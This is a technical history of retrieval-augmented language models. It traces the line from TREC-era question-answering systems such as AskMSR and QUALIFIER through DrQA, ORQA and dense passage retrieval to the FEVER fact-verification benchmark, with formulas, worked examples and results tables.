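# History of retrieval-augmented language models, from open-domain question answering to search assistants

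## What retrieval augmentation is and where it came from

A retrieval-augmented language model looks up text from an external source and uses it to answer. Chatbots that search the web before replying work this way, as do research agents that read many pages and return a report with citations. The technique's usual name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), dates from 2020, but programs that answer questions by searching a collection of text are much older.

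A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given all the tokens before it. *Foundations of GenIR* (Ai, Zhan and Liu, 2025) writes this probability as P(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t). To write an answer, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Training runs the model over an enormous collection of text and adjusts its parameters, often billions of numbers, to improve its predictions. Developers then usually train it further on sample instructions with good responses, and on human judgements of which responses are better.

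A language model's parameters pick up facts during training, because a model that encodes something about Vesuvius is better at predicting the rest of a sentence about Pompeii. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. If the training text stops in June, the parameters hold nothing about the result of a July election, and developers can add it to them only by training the model again. Nobody can inspect the parameters to find the sentence a fact came from. Even without information about a subject, a model still assigns a probability to every possible next word, so it may well write something fluent but false. Researchers call this a hallucination, a term that also covers statements unsupported by the sources the model used.

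Retrieval lets a language model use facts from a corpus, a collection of texts that a system can search, as well as facts it learned in training. Suppose the corpus is a newspaper archive and someone asks which volcano destroyed the ancient city of Pompeii, an example Yang and Chua worked through in *QUALIFIER* in 2003. A present-day system would first split the archive into passages of perhaps a hundred words each. A retriever would then select the few passages that look most relevant to the question. An older method, sparse retrieval, matches words and gives rare ones more weight, so "Pompeii" counts for more than "city". It has some trouble here because the relevant passages are about Mount Vesuvius erupting and burying Roman cities, and they share very few words with the question. Dense retrieval addresses this by representing each text as a list of numbers called an embedding. Training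 gives related texts similar embeddings, even when one says "destroyed" and the other "buried". The retriever turns the question into an embedding and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest.

The system then uses either a reader or a generator to produce the answer. A reader extracts the answer from a passage as a span of words, such as "Mount Vesuvius". A generator is a language model that takes the question and the passages as input and writes its own sentence, such as "Mount Vesuvius buried Pompeii in AD 79". Either way, the system can attach the article that the passage came from so the person who asked can read it.

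### True, supported, traceable

The Pompeii answer has three separate good properties. It is true, and the passage supports it, meaning that a reader will find the claim there. It is also traceable, because the system kept a record of the source.

In 2001, a question about the governor of Alaska showed that an answer can be true and cite a document without being supported by that document. AskMSR, a question-answering system from Microsoft Research, had entered a public test that required each answer to come with a document from a fixed newspaper collection. *Data-Intensive Question Answering* (Brill, Lin and colleagues, 2001) reports that AskMSR named Tony Knowles, who was governor that year. The system had found his name on the web, but the newspapers were older and supported a different answer, Steve Cowper, who was governor in 1989. A system faithful to the archive would have returned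 Cowper with a supporting article, and would have misinformed anyone who wanted to know who was governor in 2001. A language model answering from its parameters might correctly produce "Knowles" but give no source to check.

Such cases were fairly common. The test's strict score counted a right answer only if the document supported it, while the lenient score counted any right answer. AskMSR failed on 49.2 percent of questions by the strict score and 40.0 percent by the lenient one, so roughly 15 percent of the questions it got right came without a supporting document. This was partly because of how the system found documents. It searched the collection for the question's words plus the answer, but didn't require the document to contain the answer.

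Builders of retrieval-augmented models promised three benefits, all of which researchers later tested. First, developers could update the system's knowledge without retraining, because changing the corpus changes what the system can look up. Second, models could be smaller, because their parameters need not store facts that are in the corpus. Third, answers could come with provenance, a record of which source each statement came from. Provenance lets readers who check the sources catch false or unsupported answers, but it does not by itself prevent them.

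### Question answering at TREC

AskMSR entered the question-answering track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. The track ran from 1999 to 2007. According to NIST's *Overview* of the first year, it was the first large-scale evaluation of question answering with no restriction on subject. The organisers set 200 questions that year but excluded two from the scoring because judges found no answer to them in the collection, according to NIST's *TREC-8 QA Data*. The best systems found a correct response to more than two thirds of the questions. Fairly crude word matching was good enough when a response could be a paragraph of 250 bytes, but not when the limit was 50 bytes.

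By 2002, systems in the TREC question answering track had to return only the answer, drawn from a collection of more than a million newspaper articles. The organisers also introduced a new score that tested whether a system could recognise when it had found a correct answer, as Voorhees explains in *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*.

Most entrants settled on much the same pipeline, which *Forgotten History or Test-of-Time?* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs. A question-analysis module identified the expected type of answer, such as a person, date or city, and turned the question into search terms. A search engine narrowed the collection to a few documents or passages. A final module extracted strings of the right type, ranked them and checked them against the evidence. The checking could be elaborate. IBM's PIQUANT had a "sanity checker" to throw out implausible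 candidates, and the company LCC developed a logic prover.

AskMSR left out most of this machinery and relied instead on answers being repeated across the web. The 2001 collection held fewer than a million documents, and only 37 of that year's questions had a correct answer in 25 or more of them, so a system often had to recognise the answer in one awkward phrasing. Search engines covered more than two billion web pages, and at least one of those pages probably gave the answer in almost the same words as the question.

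To answer the question of where the Louvre Museum is, AskMSR used hand-written rules to produce fragments of a likely answer, such as "the Louvre Museum is located", and sent each one to Google. It collected up to 100 page summaries per fragment and cut the nearby text into strings of one to three words. Each summary that contained a string added the weight of its query to the string's score. An exact phrase might have a weight of 5, while a loose pair of keywords might have a weight of 1. Filters then raised the scores of strings of the expected type, and a last step joined overlapping strings into longer ones. "In Paris France" came out at 59 percent, ahead of "museums" at 12 percent and "hostels" at 10 percent.

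This worked surprisingly well. In *An Analysis of the AskMSR Question-Answering System* (2002), Brill, Dumais and Banko tested the system on 500 questions from an earlier TREC, and for 61 percent of them a correct answer was among its five guesses. About a third of the apparent failures were not really wrong, because either the facts had changed since the newspapers went to press or the answer key omitted a correct answer. Counting repetitions guards against an error on a single page, though presumably not against a mistake that thousands of pages share.

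Brill and colleagues wanted to avoid misleading users. "A wrong answer is often worse than no answer," they wrote, so they tried to predict when the system would answer incorrectly. They trained a decision tree to predict failure from the wording of the question, but it did not generalize to the next year's questions. The score of the top-ranked answer was a better predictor, though it correlated only weakly with success (0.363).

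### QUALIFIER and Watson

QUALIFIER, which Hui Yang and Tat-Seng Chua built at the National University of Singapore, also went to the web, but for search terms rather than answers. It sent the question's main words to Google and collected the words that appeared near them in the results. For each pair of a nearby word w and a question word q, it computed

Prob(w) = (instances where w and q appear together) / (instances where either appears).

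For the Pompeii question, the top-scoring words included "vesuvius", "79", "roman" and "herculaneum". QUALIFIER then consulted WordNet, a database of English words with their synonyms and definitions. Adding WordNet's words directly brought in more noise than information, so the system used them only to raise the weight of words it had already found on the web. It then added the best words, up to 20 of them, to the query, which for Pompeii became "volcano destroyed ancient city Pompeii vesuvius eruption 79 ad roman herculaneum". This query already contained the answer, Vesuvius, but the system still had to find a document in the collection that supported it and pick out the name.

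The longer query could match too few documents, because QUALIFIER used Boolean search, which returns only documents that contain every term. Few newspaper articles contain all eleven of those words. When the system found no answer, it dropped one of the added words and repeated the search and extraction, up to five times. If every attempt failed, it returned NIL, the track's code for no answer. Yang and Chua called this method successive constraint relaxation.

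Retrying the search with a relaxed query seems to have mattered a great deal. On the 500 questions of TREC 2002, a single Boolean search gave a correct answer for 38.6 percent, and allowing five relaxations raised that to 58.0 percent. The single search did worse than a version of QUALIFIER with no outside words (43.8 percent), probably because the extra words made the query too strict. A looser search that ranked documents by similarity reached 26.6 percent when used alone. Yang and Chua had chosen some settings, such as the number of web results to read, using these same questions, which would normally inflate a system's score. But the official result was consistent with this figure, as QUALIFIER answered 290 of the 500. LCC's PowerAnswer, a logic-based system, won with 415, and IBM's PIQUANT answered 179.

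PIQUANT's successor, Watson, beat Brad Rutter and Ken Jennings, the most successful players in the history of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in February 2011 (IBM, *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*). Watson had to play without an internet connection because the human contestants had none (Computing Community Consortium, 2011), so it carried its own corpus of some 200 million pages. For each clue, it ran many searches, generated many candidate answers and scored each candidate on several kinds of evidence. IBM's team used about 25,000 old clues to train the weights that combined these scores into an estimated probability that the answer was right. Watson pressed the buzzer only when that probability passed a threshold, because a wrong response on *Jeopardy!* costs money.

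### How much of this was already retrieval augmentation?

Zhao and colleagues argued in August 2026 that nearly all of retrieval augmentation predates large language models. They trace four ideas now associated with these models to working systems of the early 2000s or before: combining retrieval with answer production, bringing in outside knowledge, verifying answers, and refining a query over several rounds. Most TREC teams treated the search engine as a black box and worked on the steps before and after it, which is also how most RAG systems work. Zhao and colleagues therefore see a large language model as a new "interface layer" on top of an old architecture. They say researchers lost sight of this history because their communities split, terms changed, and earlier work is quickly forgotten in fast-moving fields.

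Zhao and colleagues' favourite example is QUALIFIER, which they describe as an early version of "agentic" RAG, in which a model searches, looks at what it found and searches again. Chua is one of the paper's authors, so some partiality is to be expected. They credit the relaxation loop for QUALIFIER's lead over systems that searched only once. The 2003 experiments give this some support, since 38.6 percent of 500 is 193 questions, about level with the 184 that the University of Waterloo's MultiText system answered. But LCC's PowerAnswer beat QUALIFIER by 125 questions. Zhao and colleagues exclude LCC's method, as published the year before, from RAG's ancestry because it relied on strict pattern matching and not on retrieval. If that also holds for PowerAnswer, the best system of 2002 was not an ancestor of RAG.

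Modern systems can also resemble earlier ones without descending from them. Zhao and colleagues themselves say that later researchers often rediscovered the early methods instead of reusing them. That is a good reason to read the old papers, but weaker evidence that modern systems grew out of them.

Two things were new, and one was learned retrieval. AskMSR's developers wrote its rewriting rules by hand, and QUALIFIER relied on word counts and a dictionary. Watson went a step further by learning how to weigh evidence. Later researchers trained the retriever itself on examples of questions and the passages that answer them, so nobody had to supply the link between "destroyed" and "buried". As late as 2017, the influential system DrQA still searched by matching words and learned only how to read the passages it found. The RAG system of 2020 trained its retriever and generator together.

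The other is free-form generation. Zhao and colleagues treat this mostly as a change in implementation, which seems to understate its importance. AskMSR's answers at TREC averaged 14.6 bytes, about the length of "Mount Vesuvius". A system that copies a string can copy the wrong one, but the string does appear in some document. A generator can explain, compare and combine passages, which no TREC system could do, but it can also write a sentence that appears in none of them, or mix what it retrieved with what its parameters hold. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that generated answers may not match the retrieved evidence and that this makes support harder to judge. A TREC assessor could open one document to see whether it supported the answer, but someone judging a generated answer of several paragraphs has to check the support for every sentence.

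## Finding passages and extracting answers

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers replaced the hand-built parts of the TREC pipeline with trained neural networks, first the reader and then the retriever. Like the TREC systems, the new systems copied their answers out of documents.

### Reading a single paragraph

Training a reader takes many examples, and *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) provided 107,785 from 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers saw one paragraph at a time, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted each answer in the text. A system gets the same paragraph with the question, so it only has to choose a span, without searching for the passage. In one example, the paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the question is what causes precipitation to fall. To answer "gravity", the system has to work out that "under" marks a cause, not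 a place.

The main score is exact match, the percentage of answers that are identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. It is strict enough that people scored only 77.0, mostly because they disagreed about how much to highlight, for example whether to choose "monsoon trough" or "movement of the monsoon trough". Rajpurkar and colleagues' own system, which used hand-designed features, scored 40.4. By February 2017 the best neural networks scored about 70.

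### DrQA

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) tested how well such a reader would do if the system had to find the paragraph itself among 5,075,182 Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia may state a fact only once, whereas AskMSR could rely on the web to repeat an answer many times. Chen and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because its editors keep it current, and noted that their system, DrQA, could use other collections instead, even "daily updated newspapers". This was an early version of the hope that developers could update a system by changing its corpus.

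DrQA's retriever ranks articles by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). A word's weight in an article grows with the number of times it occurs there and shrinks with the number of articles that contain it. In a simple version,

weight = (occurrences in the article) × log(N / n),

where N is the number of articles and n is the number that contain the word. With five million articles and natural logarithms, one occurrence of a word found in 500 articles has a weight of 9.2, and one occurrence of a word found in 500,000 has a weight of 2.3. An article scores well if it shares heavily weighted words with the question.

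Counting single words ignores their order, so DrQA also counts pairs of neighbouring words. Wikipedia contains too many different pairs to list efficiently, so the system uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number, to assign each pair to one of 2^24 bins (about 16.8 million). It then counts the pairs in each bin. Different pairs occasionally share a bin, but this does little harm. With word pairs, the top five articles contained the answer for 77.8 percent of SQuAD questions, compared with 76.1 percent without them and 62.7 percent for Wikipedia's own search engine.

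DrQA's reader then goes through every paragraph of the five articles. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes text one word at a time while carrying forward a summary of what it has read. It runs in both directions, so each word's representation reflects the words on either side. The reader also receives clues about each word, including whether it occurs in the question and how similar it is to the question's words, so that "car" can match "vehicle". The network turns the question into a vector **q** and the paragraph's i-th word into a vector **p**_i, and scores each word as a possible start or end of the answer:

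P_start(i) ∝ exp(**p**_i W_s **q**)  and  P_end(i) ∝ exp(**p**_i W_e **q**).

The reader learns the matrices W_s and W_e during training. It picks the short span with the highest product of start and end scores. It compares spans from different paragraphs by their raw scores, because probabilities that add up to one within each paragraph would make the best span in an irrelevant paragraph look better than it is.

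On SQuAD's development questions, exact match fell steeply as the reader had more text to deal with.

| What the reader received | Exact match |
|---|---|
| The right paragraph | 69.5 |
| The right article | 49.4 |
| Five articles retrieved from all of Wikipedia | 27.1 |

Retrieval did not cause the first 20 points of this fall, because the reader was given the right article. An article contains many sentences on the same topic as the question, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the reader often chose the wrong one. Retrieval errors explain part of the next 22 points, since none of the five articles contained the answer for 22.2 percent of questions. If those questions were otherwise typical, missing them would lower the score by about 11 points (22.2 percent of 49.4). Much of the rest presumably came from reading five articles instead of one, which gave the reader more wrong sentences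 to choose from.

The questions were also part of the problem, because crowdworkers wrote them while looking at a particular paragraph. For example, the SQuAD question "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" is easy to answer with its paragraph at hand, but otherwise nobody can tell which faculty is meant.

### Questions from people who wanted to know

In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by using real Google searches, such as "what color was john wilkes booth's hair". They took queries of at least eight words that several people had entered, filtered them for questions, and kept those with a Wikipedia page among the top five search results. Annotators then looked for the answer on that page. They marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, for 49 percent of the examples, and a short answer for 36 percent. Kwiatkowski and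 colleagues kept the questions that the page did not answer because they considered deciding whether to answer at all "a core part" of the task.

*Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) turned this dataset into a test of search. It discarded the Wikipedia pages and kept only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens, which left 79,168 for training and 3,610 for testing. This version became the standard for open-domain work, but it no longer tests whether a system can recognise that it has no answer, which TREC's organisers had tested in 2002.

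Lee and colleagues argued that learned retrieval matters most when the person asking doesn't know the answer. People who already know it tend to put hints in the question, often in words that the source also uses. Word matching works less well when the question has fewer of those words.

The word-matching method they had to beat was BM25, a refinement of TF-IDF that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) dates to work by Robertson and colleagues in 1994. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the score of a document d for a question q as

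BM25(d, q) = Σ_t IDF(t) · f(t,d)(k₁ + 1) / [f(t,d) + k₁(1 − b + b·|d|/avgdl)].

The sum runs over the question's words t. IDF(t) is larger for rarer words, f(t,d) is the number of times t occurs in d, |d| is the document's length, and avgdl is the average document length. The constants k₁ and b are adjustable. With k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, one occurrence in a document of average length multiplies the word's IDF by 1.0, two occurrences by 1.31, and ten by 1.74. Repeating a word therefore adds little to a document's score. In a document twice the average length, the multiplier for one occurrence falls to 0.84, because longer documents are more likely to contain any given word by chance.

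Lee and colleagues' system, ORQA, replaces this formula with embeddings computed by BERT, a Google language model that represents each word using the text on both sides of it. ORQA divides Wikipedia into 13 million blocks and represents each block and each question as 128 numbers. Training is hard to start because the data contain only questions and answers, so the system learns from a question only when it retrieves a block that contains the answer. An untrained retriever fetches blocks more or less at random and almost never finds one with the answer.

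Lee and colleagues solved this by first training the retriever on the inverse cloze task. An ordinary cloze test involves filling in text missing from a passage, whereas in the inverse task the retriever is given a sentence and must identify the passage it came from. For example, they took this sentence out of a passage about zebras: "They are generally slower than horses, but their great stamina helps them outrun predators." The retriever had to pick the rest of the passage out of a batch of thousands. The sentence doesn't contain the word "zebra", so matching words is not enough. Wikipedia provides millions of such examples without hand labeling.

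Lee and colleagues removed the sentence from its passage in 90 percent of cases and left it in for the rest, so the retriever also learned to treat shared words as evidence of a match. Always removing the sentence lowered exact match on Natural Questions by almost 10 points, while never removing it lowered the score by 6 points and gave results almost identical to BM25's.

After the warm-up, ORQA trained its reader and the question half of its retriever together. This was a partial version of the end-to-end training that Chen and colleagues had proposed as future work. ORQA scored 33.3 on Natural Questions, compared with 26.5 for BM25 with the same type of reader. But ORQA's 128-number summaries lose detail. When asked when *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down* came out, it retrieved a passage about the series and gave the date of the first book, while BM25 found the right date.

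### Dense passage retrieval

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, showed that the warm-up was often unnecessary. Their retriever, DPR, learns directly from questions paired with passages that answer them. It has two encoders, both of which start as copies of BERT. One turns a question into 768 numbers, E_Q(q), and the other does the same for a passage, E_P(p). The score is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

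sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p).

A network that processed the question and passage together could score their match more accurately, but it would have to run on every passage for every question. DPR encodes questions and passages separately, so it can embed all 21,015,324 of its 100-word Wikipedia passages in advance and embed only the question when it arrives. DPR's reader does process the question and passage together, but only for the 100 or fewer passages retrieved.

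Training compares the right passage p⁺ with wrong passages p⁻, using the loss

L = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / ( e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻) ) ].

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right passage. The loss is near zero when this probability is near one, and it grows as the probability falls. Such losses are called contrastive because the model learns by contrasting right examples with wrong ones.

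The wrong passages, called negatives, come mostly from the same batch, the group of questions that the model trains on in one step. If a batch holds 128 questions with their passages, the other 127 passages can serve as negatives for each question. The model has already embedded them, so these in-batch negatives require almost no extra computation. Karpukhin and colleagues also added one harder negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranked highly although it did not contain the answer.

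A batch of two questions shows how this works. "Who is the bad guy in Lord of the Rings?" should match a passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron", and "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?" should match a passage about the Irish Sea. Suppose the hard negatives are a passage about where the films were shot and one about British Cycling. BM25 actually ranked the cycling passage first for the second question because it mentions England and Ireland so often. The scores below are invented, and the right passages are in bold.

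| | Sauron | Irish Sea | Film locations | British Cycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad guy | **4** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Body of water | 0 | **2** | 0 | 3 |

For the first question, the right passage's probability is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰ + e² + e⁰) = 54.6 / 64.0 = 0.85, and the loss is −log 0.85 = 0.16. For the second question, the probability is e² / (e⁰ + e² + e⁰ + e³) = 7.4 / 29.5 = 0.25, and the loss is 1.38. The batch's average loss is 0.77, and nearly all of it comes from the second question.

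Training then adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of right passages and lower those of wrong ones. It pushes each wrong passage's score down in proportion to the passage's current probability, which for the second question is 0.68 for British Cycling but only 0.03 for Sauron. If training raised the Irish Sea's score to 4 and lowered British Cycling's to 1, the loss would fall to 0.08. Without the two hard negatives, the second question's initial loss would have been only 0.13, and training would have done little to teach the model to distinguish the Irish Sea passage from the British Cycling one.

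Karpukhin and colleagues' experiments support this. They measured top-20 accuracy, the percentage of questions for which at least one of the 20 highest-ranked passages contains the answer. On the Natural Questions development set, training with seven wrong passages from elsewhere in the training data gave an accuracy of 63.1 percent, while training with seven from the same batch gave 69.1 percent. Using 127 from the batch raised this to 73.0 percent, and adding the BM25 negatives raised it to 78.0 percent.

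On the test questions, DPR's top-20 accuracy was 78.4 percent, compared with 59.1 percent for BM25. Even when trained on only 1,000 examples, DPR beat BM25 on the development questions. But embedding Wikipedia for DPR took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and indexing the embeddings took another 8.5 hours, while building a BM25 index took about half an hour.

Better retrieval also led to better answers. The table gives exact-match scores on five datasets, with each system trained on one dataset at a time.

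| Dataset | Asker knew the answer | BM25 with ORQA's type of reader | ORQA | BM25 with DPR's reader | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | 26.5 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 41.5 |
| WebQuestions | No | 17.7 | 36.4 | 29.9 | 34.6 |
| CuratedTREC | No | 21.3 | 30.1 | 24.9 | 25.9 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 47.1 | 45.0 | 52.4 | 56.8 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 33.2 | 20.2 | 38.1 | 29.8 |

DPR scored 41.5 on Natural Questions, against ORQA's 33.3, but some of that lead came from a better reader. BM25 gained 6 points when paired with DPR's reader, reaching 32.6, almost level with ORQA. The gap between that score and DPR's 41.5 is a fairer measure of what the retriever added, because both systems use the same reader design. ORQA was still ahead on WebQuestions and CuratedTREC, which have few training examples, so its retriever's pretraining probably helped there. DPR overtook it on both after training on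 several datasets together.

On SQuAD, unlike the other datasets, BM25 beat DPR in both exact match and top-20 accuracy (68.8 percent to 63.2). Karpukhin and colleagues suggested two reasons. The crowdworkers had the passage in front of them and reused its words, which suits BM25, and the questions come from only about 500 articles, which heavily skews the training data. Lee and colleagues had already advised against using SQuAD for this kind of research because it draws on so few articles. Their broader claim, that BM25 is sufficient when askers know the answer, looks doubtful because DPR won on TriviaQA. The people who wrote TriviaQA's questions knew the answers but had not seen the passages, so having seen the passage seems to matter more than knowing the answer.

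All of this work aimed at accuracy. Rajpurkar and colleagues, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues, wanted to advance natural language understanding, and the builders of DrQA, ORQA and DPR wanted more correct answers on benchmarks. None of them presented truthfulness as a goal. Karpukhin and colleagues mentioned in passing that retrieved passages let users verify an answer, but they did not test whether the passages supported the answers. Top-20 accuracy cannot show this, because it counts any passage that contains the answer's words. Lee and colleagues gave the example of a question asking how many districts Alabama has, where the answer is seven. A passage calling Alabama "one of seven states" that tax food in a certain way contains the right word but is not evidence for the answer. Exact match on these test sets also scored a wrong answer the same as no answer, so it did not reward systems for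 abstaining, whereas Watson lost money for wrong answers.

### Repeated questions and unfamiliar subjects

Two studies soon showed that these scores overstated what the systems could do. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, compared the test questions with the training questions. In Natural Questions, 63.6 percent of the test answers also appeared as answers in the training data. Annotators checked a sample of 1,000 test questions and found that 32.5 percent were rewordings of a training question, often differing by only a word or two. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" appears in the training set as "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

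DPR's exact match score was 69.4 on questions repeated from the training data, 34.6 when only the answer had appeared there, and 19.3 when neither had. Lewis and colleagues also built a program that answered each question by repeating the answer to the most similar training question. It scored 26.7 overall without reading any passage, about the same as the BM25 system in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

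Retrieval still helped with new questions. BART, a language model that Lewis and colleagues trained to answer without any documents, scored 67.6 on repeated questions but 0.8 when neither question nor answer had appeared in training. So DPR's 19.3 is low, but most of it must reflect an ability to find and read new text. Lewis and colleagues did not test BM25 with DPR's reader, so it isn't clear how much of DPR's lead over BM25 came from repeated questions.

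The other study, *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), tested retrievers on subjects they had not been trained on. Karpukhin and colleagues had already run a small test of this kind. They trained DPR only on Natural Questions, and it still beat BM25 by about 15 points in top-20 accuracy on WebQuestions and CuratedTREC. But like Natural Questions, those datasets contain short factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. *BEIR* assembled 18 datasets that also covered biomedical papers, financial questions, tweets, news and arguments. It scored each retriever from 0 to 1 by how well the retriever placed relevant documents near the top of its first ten results.

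On average, DPR scored 47.7 percent below BM25, and it beat BM25 on only one of the 18 datasets, Natural Questions, which it had trained on. On biomedical questions it scored 0.127 against BM25's 0.465. DPR was an extreme case among dense retrievers. The best of the others, trained on a much larger set of web searches, scored only 2.8 percent below BM25. The best system overall, which scored 11 percent above BM25, used BM25 to find 100 candidates and a neural network to reorder them.

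Some of the gap arose because the way researchers had built the datasets put dense retrievers at a disadvantage. Annotators cannot judge every document, so they judge those that existing search systems return, often word-matching ones, and the scoring treats the rest as irrelevant. On a collection of COVID-19 papers, annotators had not judged 30.6 percent of DPR's top ten results, compared with 6.4 percent of BM25's. When Thakur and colleagues judged the missing ones, DPR's score rose from 0.332 to 0.445, still far below BM25's, which rose from 0.656 to 0.668. ANCE, one of the better dense retrievers, went from just behind BM25 to clearly ahead.

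### Sparse and dense retrieval in 2025 and 2026

Dense retrievers have since become much better. In *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, Velev (2026) compared 33 retrievers on 14 of the BEIR datasets and other tests. BM25 averaged 0.427 on BEIR and DPR 0.251, but NV-Embed-v2, a dense retriever built on a large language model, reached 0.612, and the much smaller GTE reached 0.587. Sparse retrieval has also changed. SPLADE-v3 still represents texts by weighted words, but a neural network chooses the weights and can add related words missing from the text. It averaged 0.508 on BEIR and beat every other retriever on a large set of web searches. No retriever did best on every test, and BM25 was the fastest.

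Dense retrieval also has a limit that more training may not remove. A fixed-length list of numbers cannot represent every combination of documents that a question might call for. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) demonstrates this with very simple queries of the form "who likes X". BM25 came close to a perfect score, while retrievers that represent each text as a single embedding did much worse, and training them on similar queries did not help much. This may be related to a weakness that Karpukhin and colleagues had noticed in DPR. Given a question about who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, DPR missed the rare name and returned a passage about a Norwegian actor who had played Thor Heyerdahl.

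Whether BM25 or dense retrieval works better depends on the documents. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares them on four Indian regulatory documents, and BM25 did better on two and dense retrieval on the other two. Many developers therefore use both, and *Hierarchical BM25* (2026) describes running them side by side and merging the results as standard practice. BM25 is also still used with search agents, as one of two retrievers for the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark (*Beyond Semantic Similarity*, 2026). Karpukhin and colleagues had tried combining the two methods in 2020 by adding their scores. On SQuAD this beat either method alone, with a top-20 accuracy of 71.5 percent, but on Natural Questions it did slightly worse than DPR alone. Velev recommends choosing retrievers that fail on different questions, because two dense retrievers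 of similar design tend to miss the same ones.

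## Checking claims against evidence

Question-answering benchmarks gave full credit for an answer with the right words, even if the retrieved passage didn't support it. *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification; Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) made evidence part of the score. It gives a system a claim instead of a question. The system searches Wikipedia for sentences that bear on the claim, then labels the claim supported, refuted or "not enough info". The last label again tests whether a system can recognise that it has no answer.

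Choosing the label is a form of textual entailment, also called natural language inference. Given two texts, a system decides whether the first, if true, gives good reason to believe the second, to reject it, or neither. Entailment tests normally supply both texts, but in FEVER the system has to find the first one itself. Finding it can be harder than finding the answer to a question. To refute the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai, a system needs a sentence such as "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island", which doesn't mention Fiji.

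### Writing and labelling the claims

A team of 50 annotators produced FEVER's 185,445 claims. They wrote single-fact claims based on sentences in the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages. They could also draw on the first sentences of linked pages, which made some claims harder to check. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, swapping in a similar or dissimilar person, thing or relation, or making them more general or more specific. Only some of these changes made a claim false.

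In a second stage, annotators labelled each claim without knowing which sentence it came from, and recorded the sentences that justified the label. They were supposed to ignore their own knowledge. For example, Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but Thorne and colleagues advised against marking "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted, because a person can have two citizenships. This rule is hard to apply consistently. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) gives the example of a claim that the superhero Rogue appears in Canadian comic books. FEVER labels it refuted because Wikipedia places her in American ones, although a character could appear in both.

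FEVER tests whether Wikipedia supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting.

### The FEVER score

A system earns a point for a claim if

predicted label = correct label, and E ⊆ R for at least one evidence set E,

where R is the set of sentences the system returns, of which at most five count, and each E is a minimal set of sentences that settles the claim. The second condition does not apply to "not enough info" claims. The FEVER score is the percentage of claims that earn a point.

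One claim in FEVER is that the Rodney King riots happened in the most populous county in the United States. Supporting it requires two sentences from different pages, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and the other giving the county's rank. A system that returns the first sentence and four others about the riots, then labels the claim supported, scores zero even though the label is right. Nothing it returned concerns the county's population, so the label must have come from a guess or from parametric knowledge. About 17 percent of FEVER's claims require combining sentences.

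Thorne and colleagues' baseline used DrQA's retriever to fetch five articles, picked five sentences from them with a similar word-matching method, and passed these to an entailment model. It labeled 50.91 percent of test claims correctly, but scored only 31.87 percent with the evidence requirement. A program that always answered "not enough info" would have scored 33.33 percent, because a third of the test claims have that label.

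Retrieval was the main weakness. Among development claims that needed evidence, the five retrieved articles contained a complete set of evidence for 55 percent, and the five selected sentences contained one for 44 percent. When Thorne and colleagues supplied the right sentences, the entailment model labelled 81 percent of claims correctly.

Claims labelled "not enough info" came with no evidence, which made it hard to train the model to recognise them. Thorne and colleagues tried pairing these claims with random Wikipedia sentences and with sentences from the retriever's top-ranked page. Random sentences worked better when the model was given the right evidence (88 percent), but worse in the full system, where the score was 23.5 percent, against 32.6 percent with sentences from the top-ranked page. Training on random sentences attached the label only to irrelevant text, so the model tended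 to classify a claim as supported or refuted when the retriever returned a sentence that was on topic but inconclusive. DPR's hard negatives addressed much the same problem in retrieval.

The score was also somewhat too strict because annotators had not found all the evidence. In about 22 percent of 961 sampled errors, the baseline had retrieved valid evidence that the annotators had missed.

Later in 2018, 23 teams entered a public competition on a new set of test claims, and 19 beat the baseline. The table gives results from *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Precision is the percentage of returned sentences that were in the annotated evidence, and recall is the percentage of claims needing evidence for which the system returned a complete set of evidence.

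| System | Correct label | FEVER score | Evidence precision | Evidence recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC-NLP | 68.2 | 64.2 | 42.3 | 70.9 |
| UCL Machine Reading Group | 67.6 | 62.5 | 22.2 | 82.8 |
| Athene | 65.5 | 61.6 | 23.6 | 85.2 |
| Papelo | 61.1 | 57.4 | 92.2 | 50.0 |
| Baseline | 48.8 | 27.5 | 11.3 | 47.9 |

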